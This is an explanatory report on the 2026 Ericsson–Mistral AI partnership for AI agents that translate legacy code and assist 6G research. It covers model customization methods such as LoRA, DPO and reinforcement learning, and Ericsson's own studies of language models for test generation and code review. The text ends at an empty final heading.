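# The Ericsson and Mistral AI partnership on AI for telecom networks

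## What Ericsson and Mistral AI agreed in February 2026

On February 19, 2026, the Swedish network equipment maker Ericsson and the French company Mistral AI announced a partnership to research and develop AI agents. An AI agent is a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, that works in steps towards a goal and uses tools such as compilers or simulators. The companies named three uses: translating old software into other programming languages, assisting research on 6G (the generation of mobile technology after 5G), and automating complex work inside Ericsson's Networks organization, which develops and sells equipment for mobile networks.

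The announcement's date comes from Ericsson's list of announcements, *Latest news*, and matches the one in the trade site Telecom Ramblings' archive, *Press Releases for eric*. The announcement is a few hundred words long, including two quotations, and names no signatories. It remains the main public source on what the companies agreed.

### The two companies

Ericsson has worked in communications technology for 150 years. Its main customers are operators, the companies that run telecom networks and sell phone and data service. Most of its sales come from mobile networks, above all the radio access network (RAN), which includes the antennas, radios and processors that connect phones to the rest of the network. In October 2025 the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported estimates by the research firm Dell'Oro that put Ericsson second in the RAN market, behind China's Huawei. In January 2026 RTÉ named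 Finland's Nokia as the only other Western supplier of network equipment.

Ericsson's *Fourth quarter and full-year report 2025* (2026) gives annual sales of 236.7 billion Swedish kronor (SEK), including SEK 151.0 billion from the Networks segment. Software made up 23 percent of sales. Ericsson spent SEK 48.9 billion on research and development, about a fifth of sales, so a tool that cut that cost by 1 percent would save nearly half a billion kronor a year. The company had reason to look for savings. It expected the RAN market to be flat in 2026, its workforce had shrunk by about 5,400 in a year to 88,826, and in January it announced 1,600 job cuts in Sweden. Business has picked up since. Telecompaper's *Ericsson returns to sales growth in Q3 with revenues up 6%* reports third-quarter 2026 sales of SEK 59.5 billion. Per Narvinger became chief executive on October 1, according to TelecomTV's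 *Per Narvinger appointed new President and CEO of Ericsson*. Narvinger had headed Business Area Networks, where the partnership began, since March 2025.

Mistral AI is a much younger and smaller company. Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded it in April 2023, and it hired its hundredth employee only in September 2024, according to Mistral AI's company profile, *Putting frontier AI in everyone's hands*. It makes language models, including a family for code called Codestral, and sells the tools and computing power to run them. Many of its models are open-weight, so customers can download the trained parameters and run the models on their own computers. This appeals to companies that don't want to send their source code to somebody else's data center, although Ericsson has not said that this was why it chose Mistral. In September 2026, Mistral announced in *Making sovereign,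 open-weight AI the technology frontier* that it had raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion. Euronews' *French start-up Mistral AI raises €3 billion in Samsung-led round* (2026) dates the news to September 8.

### Language models, old code and mobile networks

Developers train a language model on large amounts of text and code until it can predict, and therefore produce, more of the same. When asked to translate a function from one programming language to another, the model writes the version that its training makes likely, which is often right but not guaranteed to be. An agent runs the model in a loop. It compiles the new code, runs the tests, feeds any error messages back to the model and tries again.

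Legacy code is old software still in use that is hard to maintain, often because few people know its language or design. Code translation means rewriting it in another programming language so that it behaves the same. Code migration means moving a whole system to a new language or design, and translation is one part of it. Keeping the behavior the same is demanding in a radio access network, where some of the software divides the available radio spectrum among phones a thousand times a second or more. A translated program fails there if it computes the right answer even slightly too late.

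Engineers are still researching and standardizing 6G. Börje Ekholm, then Ericsson's chief executive, described it in March 2026 as infrastructure for distributing AI across devices and the cloud (IEEE ComSoc, *Ericsson and Intel collaborate to accelerate AI-Native 6G*, 2026). Much 6G research consists of writing simulations and prototypes of radio methods that are not yet standardized, so "AI-assisted development" for that research most likely means help with writing and testing such programs.

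The announcement also contains the term "carrier-grade". Carrier is another word for operator, and the industry calls equipment carrier-grade if it is reliable enough to run a public network. A common yardstick is 99.999 percent availability, which allows a little over five minutes of downtime a year. The companies did not define the term or give a figure for it.

### The wording of the announcement

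Ericsson and Mistral's broad aim is to make networks "smarter, more efficient, and more trusted". They said Mistral contributes "model customization", or adapting a general model to one customer's data and tasks. Ericsson contributes its research and its knowledge of networks, and acts as "a design partner for the platform".

Software companies use "design partner" for an early customer that works with a product while its makers are still shaping it. The customer tries the product on real problems and reports its failures, and in return usually gets early access and some influence over what the makers build next. The companies did not say which platform they meant. They may have meant Forge, a platform for training models on customers' own data, since the phrase directly follows a mention of Mistral's customization capabilities and Mistral launched Forge less than four weeks later. If so,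 Ericsson gets models fitted to its work, and Mistral gets a demanding test case for a product it will sell to others.

According to the sentence on uses, the work will "speed software delivery and strengthen network performance". It lists three uses after the word "including", so there may be others. Two are fairly concrete, but the other, custom agents for complex workflows in the Networks organization, could cover almost any multi-step task an engineer there does, from sorting fault reports to preparing a software release.

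The central commitment is that the companies will research and build the agents together. They want the agents "tailored to Ericsson's data and engineering environments". The work should bring data "closer to AI" and speed up decisions in product development and deployment. That phrase could mean further training on Ericsson's code, a search tool that adds relevant documents to the model's prompt, or running the model on Ericsson's own machines. These approaches are technically quite different and have different costs, but the wording fits all of them.

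Ericsson and Mistral mentioned neither a sale nor a stake when they described their joint research, and Mistral did not name Ericsson among the investors in its September 2025 funding round. Ericsson's *Latest news* for December 2025 includes both kinds of deal with other companies. The Saudi operator stc signed a five-year agreement for 5G hardware, software and managed services, and Ericsson announced a partnership with the software company LotusFlare, in which it said it had acquired a minority stake.

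Even so, Ericsson may well pay Mistral for licenses, computing power or engineers' time. Mistral presents Ericsson as a customer on its website, and it chose its chief revenue officer, whose job is sales, to speak for the partnership. The partnership is probably closer to joint research with a paying customer than to a pure research collaboration, but that is an inference from how the companies present the deal.

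"Networks" with a capital N is a division of Ericsson, and the "engineering environments" are also Ericsson's, so the wording does not support reading the agents as products that will run operators' networks. The trade press was not always careful about this. In *Ericsson targets telco automation with Mistral AI tie-up*, Le Maistre wrote that the agents can help telecom companies with the listed uses, and also read the deal as a step towards a "sovereign" European supplier of AI to operators. Sbeglia Nin's headline, *Ericsson, Mistral AI target AI for network ops*, refers to network operations, but the article correctly describes agents fitted to Ericsson's engineering environments and internal data systems.

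Ericsson also sells AI to operators, and it announced several such products that same week, which makes them easy to confuse with the Mistral work. On February 17 it launched Agentic rApp as a Service, which runs on Amazon's cloud. An rApp is an application that manages a radio access network through control loops of a second or longer. Le Maistre reported that the Brazilian operator Vivo was already testing the service. Ericsson's *Latest news* for that day also lists Differentiated Support, which brings AI agents into operators' own operations. Tomás (2026), in *Ericsson says telco-grade AI RAN must deliver measurable gains at scale*, reported that about 15 customers had live deployments or trials of Ericsson's AI software for radio access networks by September 2026. Ericsson has not tied any of these products to Mistral. An agent that helps staff in the Networks organization could still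 affect a customer's network indirectly, because that organization also provides services to operators. But the announced users are Ericsson's employees, and operators would feel the effects mainly through better or earlier software.

The two executives the companies quoted seem to have had different things in mind. Dag Lindbo, head of AI and emerging technologies in Ericsson's Business Area Networks, said that AI for networks "is about precision, not hype", and named code migration, 6G research and trustworthy agents. Marjorie Janiewicz, Mistral's chief revenue officer, said the partnership was about "transforming networks from the ground up".

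Ericsson could test Lindbo's version within a few months, for instance by counting how many translated modules pass their tests and how many hours engineers spend correcting the rest. Janiewicz's version would require operators' networks to change, which depends on equipment cycles, standards and customers' budgets. It would take years to show results. An excellent code translator could fully satisfy Lindbo without changing the network's design. The list of uses matches Lindbo's description much better. However, Lindbo spoke of accelerating "code migration", while the companies mention only translation in their joint text, and translating code successfully would not by itself deliver a migrated system.

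### What the companies left out

The companies gave no price. Ericsson labelled the announcement "News" rather than "Regulatory release", the label it uses for items such as the notice of its annual shareholders' meeting. That suggests it did not consider the deal important to its share price. The contract could still be very large for Mistral, since Ericsson has a research budget of SEK 48.9 billion.

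They did not state a duration either, although Ericsson has done so for other agreements. The stc agreement is for five years, and a day before the Mistral announcement Ericsson (2026) described a new research partnership with the University of Toronto as "multi-year". Without a stated duration, outsiders cannot tell whether the Mistral partnership is a pilot project of a few months or a long commitment.

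The companies did not say whether the partnership is exclusive, and their other dealings offer only partial clues. Within two weeks of the announcement, Ericsson publicized work with Intel on 6G and with T-Mobile on RAN software that runs on NVIDIA's hardware. Those projects concern chips and network software, so they don't show whether Ericsson may use a rival's language models for the tasks it gave to Mistral. Mistral lists the French operator Orange and the American network equipment maker Cisco among the organizations it works with. Samsung Electronics, which competes with Ericsson in radio access networks, led Mistral's latest funding round. It therefore looks very unlikely that Mistral promised to stay out of the rest of the telecom industry, though it may have made a narrower promise, such as not to build the same agents for Nokia.

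The most consequential gap may be who owns the resulting models. A model that Mistral has trained further on Ericsson's code retains some of what it learned in its parameters. The contract presumably settles who owns those parameters and whether Mistral may reuse the agents, or the methods behind them, for other customers. Mistral said in its September funding announcement that organizations can build on its technology without exposing their data or institutional knowledge to outsiders, but that general claim about its products does not establish who owns what under this agreement.

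The companies promised "measurable outcomes for customers" but did not specify any metrics. They published no targets for how much code to translate, what error rate is acceptable, how many hours to save or when an agent should be in use. They also gave no baseline, such as which programming languages the old code is in or how long engineers take to convert it by hand. Without a baseline, a later claim of, say, a 30 percent saving would be hard to judge.

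On May 21, 2026, Mistral AI published a short customer page about the partnership, *Ericsson advances AI for telecom networks with Mistral*, and filed it under manufacturing. The page contains none of the missing terms. It refers to a "model customization platform", which supports the reading of "design partner" given above, and lists legacy code translation and 6G research among the targets of the initial work. It doesn't mention the custom agents for the Networks organization, perhaps because the companies postponed them or because Mistral shortened the list.

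## What the companies have disclosed since

Twenty-six days after the Ericsson announcement, on March 17, 2026, Mistral launched Forge, its model-training platform. The launch text, which the French chamber of commerce in Singapore posted as *Mistral AI Launches Forge, a Sovereign AI Solution Born from Singapore Collaboration*, lists Ericsson as a partner. Ericsson's logo also appears on Mistral's product page for Forge, *Build AI models that know your enterprise*.

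The same week, ahead of the launch, Elisa Salamanca, Mistral's head of product, told the technology site VentureBeat that Mistral had worked with Ericsson to customize Codestral for translating legacy code into modern code. Her account, one paragraph in a long article about Forge, is still the only public description of something the partners have built.

Ericsson and Mistral have since disclosed very little about their partnership. The customer page of May 21 restates aims from February and gives no results. Mistral's *AI Now Summit 2026* (2026), a summary of the conference it held a week later, describes projects with Airbus, BMW and the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML but doesn't mention Ericsson. In September the Ericsson entry in Mistral's *Customers* still had its headline from May. By October Mistral had announced partnerships with the browser maker Mozilla and the data company Cloudera,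 but it had still not published a blog post about Ericsson. Ericsson does not appear to have published any results either.

This silence is weak evidence either way, since companies rarely publish details of their internal tools. Mistral does publish more detail about its work with some customers. *Building sovereign defense AI* describes a model Mistral built with DSO National Laboratories, Singapore's defense research organization. It quotes a named scientist, identifies the type of model and describes a second phase of work. It also claims leading results on tests of Southeast Asian languages but gives no scores.

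### Is "the platform" Forge?

The platform Ericsson is helping to shape as a design partner is probably Forge, though neither company has confirmed this. The wording of the February and May texts suggests it, as does Salamanca's interview, in which she used the Ericsson project as an example of what Forge is for.

According to the DSO story, Mistral and DSO trained their model with a "model development stack, later integrated into Forge", so at least one customer used parts of Forge before the product had a public name. Ericsson may have done the same.

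Another candidate is Studio, Mistral's product for building and managing AI agents, since the Ericsson agreement covers agents as well as models. But Mistral had introduced Studio in October 2025 and was already selling it by February, so it had less need of a design partner for that product.

### The claims about the customized Codestral

According to Salamanca, Ericsson has code in an internal language so specialized that no off-the-shelf model had been trained on it. Migrating the code by hand took a year, and each engineer needed six months of onboarding. She told VentureBeat that the customized model made the process "really more scalable and faster".

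She did not say how much faster. Mistral has published no figures for the lines of code migrated, the share of translations that were wrong or the hours saved. It also has not compared the model with Ericsson's engineers or with another model given the same code.

It is unclear whether the migration is finished, because Salamanca's wording could describe either a completed project or the effect Mistral expects from one. The interview took place four weeks after the announcement, which would be very little time to train a model, migrate code that normally takes a year and check the result. The work probably began before the announcement, since Mistral's Janiewicz was already saying in February that "we're customizing models", but the start date is not public.

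The six months of onboarding may matter more than the other figure she gave. A model that has learned the old language can start translating at once, but if engineers check its translations by reading the old routine beside the new one, Ericsson still has to teach them that language. It would save more onboarding time if the engineers could rely on parity tests, which run the old and new code on the same inputs and compare the outputs.

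VentureBeat may have misheard parts of the interview. In its paraphrase, Ericsson has built up "half a decade" of knowledge around an "internal calling language". Five years is short for legacy code, and "calling language" is not a standard software term. "Half a century" and "coding language" would make more sense, but that is a guess. The article has at least one other slip, since it puts the launch of Forge on a Monday but says a model Mistral released on Monday, March 16 came out "yesterday".

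Neither VentureBeat nor the two companies named the language.

### PLEX, an example of an in-house language

Ericsson has designed its own programming languages before, including PLEX (Programming Language for EXchanges), developed in the 1970s for its AXE telephone exchanges. Nothing public connects PLEX with Mistral's work. PLEX also fits poorly with Salamanca's description, because researchers have published descriptions of it and general models may well have seen some material about it. But PLEX does show why a language that one company made for its own machines can be hard to translate.

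In most programming languages, a program starts at the top and runs until it ends, but in PLEX only a signal can start a piece of code, as Erikson and Lindell explain in *The Execution Model of APZ/PLEX*. A signal might mean that somebody has picked up a phone. The code that responds can send further signals, creating new jobs. Erikson and Lisper, in *A Formal Semantics for PLEX*, call this a "fairly peculiar execution model". Each job goes into one of four queues with different priorities, and the processor runs the jobs one after another, although they look parallel.

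This order protects the data that jobs share. Suppose two calls arrive when only one line is free. The first job reads that one line is free, takes it and sets the count to zero. The second job starts only after that, finds no free line and rejects its call. The machine keeps the two jobs apart, so the programmer didn't have to write code to do it.

On a computer with two processors, both jobs could read the count at the same moment and take the same line. *Two Formal Semantics for PLEX* addresses this problem. It treats rewriting a legacy system as infeasible, because such systems usually contain several million lines of code, and instead looks for conditions under which the existing software can safely run in parallel. That judgment presumably assumed that human programmers would do the rewriting. If language models can translate such code reliably, rewriting may become feasible, but the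 problem of shared data would remain.

A translator that relied only on the grammar of PLEX would miss this, because the rule that jobs run one at a time comes from the machine and isn't written in the routine. A model trained mostly on public Java and C++ code might well turn a signal into an ordinary function call, which runs immediately instead of waiting in a queue. The result would compile and look reasonable but sometimes do things in the wrong order.

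### How Forge changes a model

Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Mistral AI Reveals Frontier-Grade AI Models for Enterprise Workflows* lists three kinds of training that Forge covers: pre-training on large internal datasets, post-training for specific tasks, and reinforcement learning. AI Central's *Own Your Intelligence* adds continued pre-training, which starts from an existing model. Mistral started from Codestral, so continued pre-training is more likely in Ericsson's case than training from scratch, but the companies have not said which of these stages they used.

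An invented routine, FREECH, shows what each stage could contribute. It runs on an old system with a job queue like the one in PLEX. When a call ends, FREECH receives the number of the radio channel the call was using. It marks the channel as free, sends a signal to a statistics routine, and then subtracts one from the count of busy channels. The statistics routine records the count.

FREECH depends on two conventions that its code doesn't explain. Channel number 0 means the call never got a channel, and other routines filter out such calls before FREECH runs. The signal waits in a queue, so the statistics routine runs only after FREECH has finished. If 12 channels were busy, the old system records 11, but a C++ version that calls the statistics routine directly records 12 because the subtraction hasn't happened yet.

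To prepare the data, Ericsson would first collect old code, manuals and any earlier translations. Forge can also generate artificial examples, including situations that Mistral says are rare in real data but matter in production. For FREECH, these might be calls with channel number 0.

In continued pre-training, the model reads the manuals and old code one token at a time (a token is a word or part of one) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual next token more probable. The penalty for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 4.6 if p is 0.01 and about 0.7 if p is 0.5. After enough training, the model can write plausible code in the old language. It has also seen the manual's explanation of the queue and many routines that depend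 on it, but it has not yet been trained to translate them.

In **supervised fine-tuning**, the model now trains on pairs, each with an old routine and a C++ version that engineers have approved. The penalty works the same way, but usually counts only the tokens of the C++ answer. If Ericsson's engineers had already migrated part of the code by hand, that work would be an obvious source of pairs. The model also learns the engineers' mistakes, so if they often replaced signals with direct calls, it will too.

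Mistral also offers fine-tuning with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small correction to them. For example, a table of 4,096 by 4,096 parameters holds about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA can express the correction as the product of two thin tables, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, which together hold about 131,000 numbers, less than 1 percent of the original. Training therefore needs much less memory.

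**Preference optimization.** Some translations are correct but unpleasant to maintain. One C++ version of FREECH might keep the old system's global variables and cryptic names, while another uses the team's existing classes. Engineers mark the second as better. Direct preference optimization (DPO), one of the methods in Forge, trains the model on such choices. It computes each version's gain, log(p_new / p_old), which measures how much more probable the version has become since this stage of training began. The penalty is −log σ(β × (gain of the preferred version − gain of the rejected one)), where σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1 and β sets how strongly the model responds to the difference. The penalty falls as the preferred version gains on the rejected one. DPO is useful for teaching the model which style engineers prefer, but it doesn't show that the code works.

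In **reinforcement learning against a test**, the model writes its own translations and a program scores them. Suppose it writes eight versions of FREECH. Three don't compile. Three compile but record 12 busy channels. The other two put the signal in a queue and record 11, as the old system does. Training makes the model more likely to write the two matching versions and less likely to write the other six, and the process is then repeated with other routines. The model can improve beyond its examples because nobody has to write the right answer in advance.

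The score reflects only what the tests check. If no test includes a call with channel number 0, a translation that mishandles such calls can still get full marks, and the training then reinforces the error. A parity test on an engineer's workstation also may not show that the new code is too slow for a radio.

The closest public example of this stage comes from finance. According to VentureBeat, Mistral helped a hedge fund build its own benchmarks and then trained a model to do better on them. For Ericsson, a compiler and a set of parity tests could serve as the benchmarks. Mistral says reinforcement learning improves how agents use tools, so an agent might learn to look up the queue rules before it translates a signal.

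Every stage can also damage skills the model already had. In *mistral-axel-2*, an individual developer called axeltta fine-tuned a small Mistral model to translate COBOL, an old business programming language, into Java, and found that it had lost some closely related text-handling skills. Forge includes regression suites, which repeat earlier tests after each round of training, and lets customers return to an older version of a model.

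### Does Ericsson need a customized model?

Salamanca accepts that existing models "can get you very far" but argues that some problems need knowledge inside the model itself. Many companies instead connect a general model to their documents and tools through a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server, a standard kind of connector. She told VentureBeat that some customers have problems that "no MCP server would ever solve". She said agents need customization too, because they have to learn a company's documents and patterns of reasoning. Mistral has an interest in this argument because it earns license fees from Forge.

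The argument is plausible for an in-house language. A general model has to identify when it needs the queue rule and find it in a manual each time. A customized model may have learned the rule from thousands of routines, along with habits that nobody wrote down. It can also be smaller, which makes it cheaper to run over millions of lines. *Test code generation at Ericsson using Program Analysis Augmented Fine Tuned LLMs* (Krishna, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model given plain prompts used functions that didn't exist in the company's code, and that fine-tuning improved results beyond what added context had achieved.

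The obvious alternative is a stronger general model given the manuals, some worked examples and a compiler. Without additional training, it could read the section on signals, translate FREECH, and correct the code after the parity test failed on the mismatch between 12 and 11. The company could also switch to a better model as soon as one came out, whereas a customized Codestral would need at least some retraining on a newer base.

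There is some evidence for this approach. *Leveraging LLMs for Automated Translation of Legacy Code* (2025) tested it on PL/SQL, a language for Oracle databases. Step-by-step guidance and a few examples in the prompt were enough for models to produce Java code that compiled and behaved correctly, although the sample was small and there were few test cases. Mistral's later work is also consistent with it. *Modernizing complex legacy code with AI agents* (2026), the company's account of moving a Fortran program to C++, describes agents, parity tests and human review but no custom training, and calls translating syntax "a largely solved task".

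Mistral limited that remark to languages that are not completely obscure, but Ericsson's language, as Salamanca describes it, is almost as obscure as possible. PL/SQL and Fortran both have public manuals and plenty of public code. Success with them is weak evidence that a model can handle a language that was not in its training data and appears only in its prompt.

The same developer's COBOL tests give a rough idea of how much the choice of general model matters. In *mistral axel 1*, a Mistral model with 3 billion parameters scored 24.3 percent on 107 fairly easy translations into Java, while the larger Mistral-Medium scored 89.5 percent. But on 24 harder tasks, even Devstral-2, a coding model with 123 billion parameters, solved only two (8.3 percent), with five attempts at each. These are one person's tests of a public language, so they aren't conclusive for Ericsson. They do suggest that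 a larger model makes up for a lot of missing specialization on simple code, but for much less when old data formats behave unusually.

Analysts also doubted that many companies need what Forge offers. Futurum Group raised the question in the title of its analysis, *Mistral Forge Takes Aim at RAG. But Who Actually Needs Custom Models?* RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means finding relevant documents and adding them to the prompt. AI Central argued that most companies lack at least one of the prerequisites for custom training, but listed telecom infrastructure among the fields where an advantage in AI is most valuable. Ericsson is a better candidate than most because it has a large body of private code and, if Salamanca's account is right, a language that general models don't know.

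Neither company has published a fair comparison between the customized Codestral and a current general model. Such a comparison would give both models the same routines, manuals and parity tests, and count the translations that pass and the hours engineers spend on the rest. Customization probably helped at the start, when the alternative was a model that had never seen the language. Its advantage in accuracy may be smaller if Ericsson has good parity tests, because a general model can use the same tests to correct its work. In that case, the stronger reasons for a customized Codestral would be the cost of each translation and the option of running it on Ericsson's own computers.

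## Ericsson's experiments with language models on its own code

In 2025, before the partnership, Ericsson engineers in India, Sweden and Poland (Krishna and colleagues) fine-tuned one of Mistral's open-weight models on Ericsson's Java code and compared it with two untuned models. Another Ericsson group published a study of automated code review the same year.

Both groups used models that Mistral and Meta released in 2023 and 2024. Current models write much better code, so the scores are a poor guide to what AI could do for Ericsson today. The experiments are still useful for learning what went wrong and which remedies helped.

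### Writing test code with Mixtral

Krishna and colleagues wanted a language model to turn English descriptions into Java code for component tests, which check how different parts of a program work together. Each step of a test in their repository has a short description, such as "connect to network element", and a block of Java that carries it out. The repository has hundreds of classes (a class bundles data with the functions, called methods, that use it) and thousands of these test blocks, which average 10.5 lines.

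Ericsson chose Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B and the roughly three times larger Mixtral 8x22B, partly because the license allows commercial use. Ericsson had therefore used Mistral's models well before the two companies announced their partnership.

Plain prompts failed so completely that the engineers didn't score the results. The model could write Java but hadn't been trained on Ericsson's repository, so it filled in likely method names. Given the prompt "add network element to field", it might call a method named "add", as many public programs do. If Ericsson's developers had named theirs "append", the code wouldn't compile.

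Their first remedy was static program analysis, which examines source code without running it. They used it to map which class owns each method and which methods each test block calls. For every test step, the engineers looked up the classes that the surrounding Java file imports and listed their public methods in the prompt, so the model could choose from real names. But the list didn't include local conventions, such as Ericsson's requirement that its code log the beginning and end of each test step.

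The engineers used RAG to show the model examples of such habits. A small language model, adapted to telecom text and Ericsson's internal data, turned each English description into a list of numbers, with similar descriptions getting similar lists. The system then found the two existing steps with the closest descriptions and put their code in the prompt. For example, the code for "Check that power is enabled" can help a lot when a model has to write "Check that device is enabled".

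The last remedy was fine-tuning with LoRA. If W is one of the model's matrices, the adapted model uses

W + (α / r) × B × A

where B has r columns, A has r rows, and training changes only B and A. The number r is the rank. It limits how many independent directions the correction can have, so a higher rank can express a more complicated change but needs more memory. Ericsson's engineers set r to 256 and α to 512, which doubles the product of B and A. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, B and A together hold 2 × 4,096 × 256 = 2,097,152 numbers, or 12.5 percent of the 16.8 million in W. That is sixteen times as many as with a rank of 16. The engineers thought that still higher ranks might work better if they had more computing power and data.

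### What the F1 score measured

Krishna and colleagues scored each generated block by comparing the methods it calls with those in the developer's original. Precision is the share of generated methods that also appear in the original. Recall is the share of the original's methods that the model produced. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the original calls five methods and the model's version calls four, of which three are correct. Precision is 3/4, recall is 3/5, and F1 is 0.9 / 1.35, or about 0.67.

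The untuned Mixtral 8x7B had a mean F1 of 0.55. Fine-tuning raised it to 0.63, while the untuned 8x22B reached 0.66. The gain of 0.08 from fine-tuning is an improvement of about 15 percent over the starting score, though the engineers described it as 8 percent. The untuned models apparently received the same lists of methods and examples, so the gain comes from fine-tuning alone. The engineers didn't score program analysis and RAG separately, so how much each contributed is unknown.

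The scores varied a lot from block to block, with standard deviations of 0.30 to 0.33, and the engineers didn't state how many blocks they tested. Assuming the two sets of scores are independent, the difference between the means would have a standard error of about 0.045 with 100 blocks, so a gain of 0.08 could be partly luck. With 1,000 blocks, the standard error would be about 0.014 and the gain would be clear. The three-point gap between the fine-tuned small model and the untuned large one is less certain in either case.

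F1 also leaves out most of what makes a test useful, including whether the code compiles. A block that calls all the right methods with the wrong inputs, or checks that the power is off when it should be on, can still score 1.0. Krishna and colleagues acknowledged that the score doesn't measure logic, but argued that a developer can repair a block much more easily if the right calls are already there. That seems plausible for ten lines of test code, though they didn't time any developers making repairs.

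The setup may also have been a little easier than real work. The prompts listed methods from classes that the Java file already imported. A developer had chosen those imports for the finished test, and someone writing a new test may not have added them yet. The engineers didn't report how well copying the most similar existing block would score. In a repository full of near-duplicates, it might score quite well.

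Code blocks without conditions generally scored very high. The poor scores came from blocks with several conditional checks and calls to Ericsson's own exceptions, the code that handles errors. The model often ignored those exceptions, even though the prompt included them. This is worrying for anyone translating old telecom software, much of which presumably handles calls, connections and equipment that fail in unusual ways.

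### Reviewing code with Llama

Before a code change goes into a product, another developer usually checks it for mistakes. Experienced reviewers are scarce, and reviewing takes time away from their own programming. In *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson*, Ramesh, Bose and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce this workload with Meta's Llama 2 and Code Llama. They did not fine-tune the models, which they considered too expensive, and they ruled out an external "black box" tool because of security concerns.

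Ericsson's tool fetches a change from Gerrit, the system where developers store and review code. It finds the complete Java method around each changed line and sends it to the model with instructions to be brief, criticize only real problems and write no new code. The surrounding method helps because a changed line can look fine until one sees how the program uses its result.

The engineers first showed experienced developers ten Java methods of different lengths, each with a model's review. Eight of the nine invited developers completed the round. Six of their comments were positive, 8 neutral and 10 negative, a more critical response than the paper's description of the surveys as "encouraging" suggests. Some developers liked the suggestions for clearer variable names. Others found reviews that were irrelevant, too wordy or wrong, including some that misidentified the types of variables.

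The developers also compared reviews from four models without knowing which model had written each one. According to the paper's text, nine experts made four comparisons each, or 36 in total, but the table of results contains only 22 votes. Ramesh and colleagues didn't explain the difference. They concluded that Code Llama with 13 billion parameters seemed best, but it and the general Llama 2 of the same size each won 7 of their 11 votes. Code Llama was ahead only in the votes between the two, which it won 2–1. The votes suggest that size helped, since the larger models won 11 of their 16 votes against smaller ones.

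Nine developers then used the tool in their daily work for 15 days. Four said it saved them time. Four rated it effective or highly effective for coding efficiency, two somewhat effective and three not very effective. Only two used it regularly, and two tried it once. When asked about poor reviews, four said the tool sometimes just explained the code, three said it focused on irrelevant areas and two said it got facts wrong.

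In a separate check, the model found the bugs that engineers had planted in 15 pieces of code, although these were fairly easy logical errors. The paper doesn't report how often the model raised false alarms on correct code, which may matter more in practice because developers soon ignore a reviewer that often flags nonexistent problems. A review took about six seconds, so speed was not a problem.

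With nine participants, none of these numbers can be precise, and four out of nine is not a rate for Ericsson's developers in general.

### Coding assistants in daily use

More people at Ericsson have used commercial assistants than either of these research tools. Yu (2025), in *Paradigm shift on Coding Productivity Using GenAI*, studied Codeium and Amazon Q, which suggest and write code inside a developer's editor. Yu worked as a developer at Ericsson and had access to its usage statistics. Codeium's weekly active users rose 57 percent, from 1,831 in the first week of 2025 to 2,874 in the seventh. Some of the increase was probably due to people returning from their Christmas holidays, since most of it came between the second and third weeks. Amazon Q had about 200 users.

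GitHub Copilot and Tabnine had few or none. Yu thought this was probably because the company worried about the security of tools that it couldn't run on its own premises or that might expose its code to outsiders. That concern favors open-weight models, which Ericsson can run itself.

Yu surveyed 18 developers, architects and operations engineers and interviewed 17 participants. Ten of the 18 worked on financial services and eight on network provisioning, so the study doesn't cover radio software. Participants estimated that the assistants saved them about 13 percent of their time. The time saved was not measured, and the estimate refers to coding tasks, so it can't be applied to Ericsson's whole research and development budget.

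The savings came mainly from routine code. Participants rated how much they had to correct the output on a five-point scale, giving 2 to documentation comments, 2.5 to refactoring (tidying code without changing what it does) and review, and 3.67 to generating code and tests. Participants with more work experience tended to be less satisfied. One architect with 15 years of experience said that for new functions that depended on the team's own build tools, "it takes longer to guide the AI" than to do the work. But a developer who needed an unfamiliar payments interface had to make only a few small changes, because the assistant could already draw on newer examples of it.

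That contrast resembles the Mixtral results. The models did well on code that looked like public code and badly where Ericsson had its own conventions. Participants complained that the assistants missed the context of their codebase and couldn't incorporate the company's design rules. A customized model should address these complaints, although better retrieval might too.

### From assistants to teams of agents

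*The AI-Native Large-Scale Agile Software Development Manifesto* (Britto, Palmgren and colleagues, May 2026) is much more ambitious than the earlier work by Ericsson's engineers. It proposes reorganizing software development around AI agents. Engineers would specify what they want and check the result. A supervising agent would divide the work among specialist agents for tasks such as requirements, tests and code review, because a single agent that handles everything eventually loses track of what it is doing. Agents would generate tests from the specification before any code is written.

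The agents would share a "semantic layer", a set of linked maps of the company's code, architecture, security risks and test results. An agent could use it to trace a requirement to the code that implements it, then to the tests and known defects. This looks like a much larger version of the map of classes and methods that Krishna and colleagues built for Mixtral. The layer is meant to give models better context, and it would work with or without a customized model.

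The manifesto contains no measurements, and some of its claims depend heavily on the setting. Britto and colleagues want engineers to keep control without approving every step, arguing that "Corrections after the fact are cheap." That is often true while code is still on Ericsson's own test machines, but much less so once an operator has installed the software at thousands of radio sites.

Russo (2026), in *Ericsson's AI-native software programme*, reported figures from a presentation that Britto gave on March 5, 2026. According to these figures, more than 1,500 engineers were using the company's agents, the time needed to write software specifications had fallen from weeks to hours, and testing and troubleshooting had gone from hours or weeks to minutes or days. Russo, a professor of software engineering, pointed out that Ericsson had not published how it arrived at these figures or any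 data on how many defects get through.

These figures are far more impressive than Yu's 13 percent, but the two probably measure different things. A specification that needs only a few days of work can take three weeks because people are waiting for meetings and approvals. If agents remove the waiting, the calendar time falls sharply, but the labor falls much less. Part of the difference may still be real, given how much agents improved in a year.

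The presentation took place two weeks after the Mistral announcement, and Russo described the program as several years old, so its results can hardly be due to the partnership. The program's tools include the command-line version of Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, so Mistral is not Ericsson's only supplier of AI for software development, regardless of the contract's terms for the tasks the two companies share.

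It is also unclear how often teams of agents are worth the extra time and tokens. Yu's doctoral thesis, *Quality Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2026), describes an experiment in which Yu and two co-authors gave 150 programming puzzles from LeetCode to four leading models of November 2025. Each model tried the puzzles both with a single prompt and as a sequence of four agents that analyzed the problem, designed a solution, wrote it and checked it. Both approaches solved 95 to 99 percent of the puzzles, but the agents took roughly four to six times as much time and as many tokens.

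The scores were already so high that extra agents could barely improve them. The puzzles were also popular and public, so the models may well have seen them in training, while much of Ericsson's code is private. The researchers limited their finding to small, self-contained tasks. It suggests that the partnership could sensibly start with one prompt and add agents for the routines on which that prompt fails.

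### The case for a customized model

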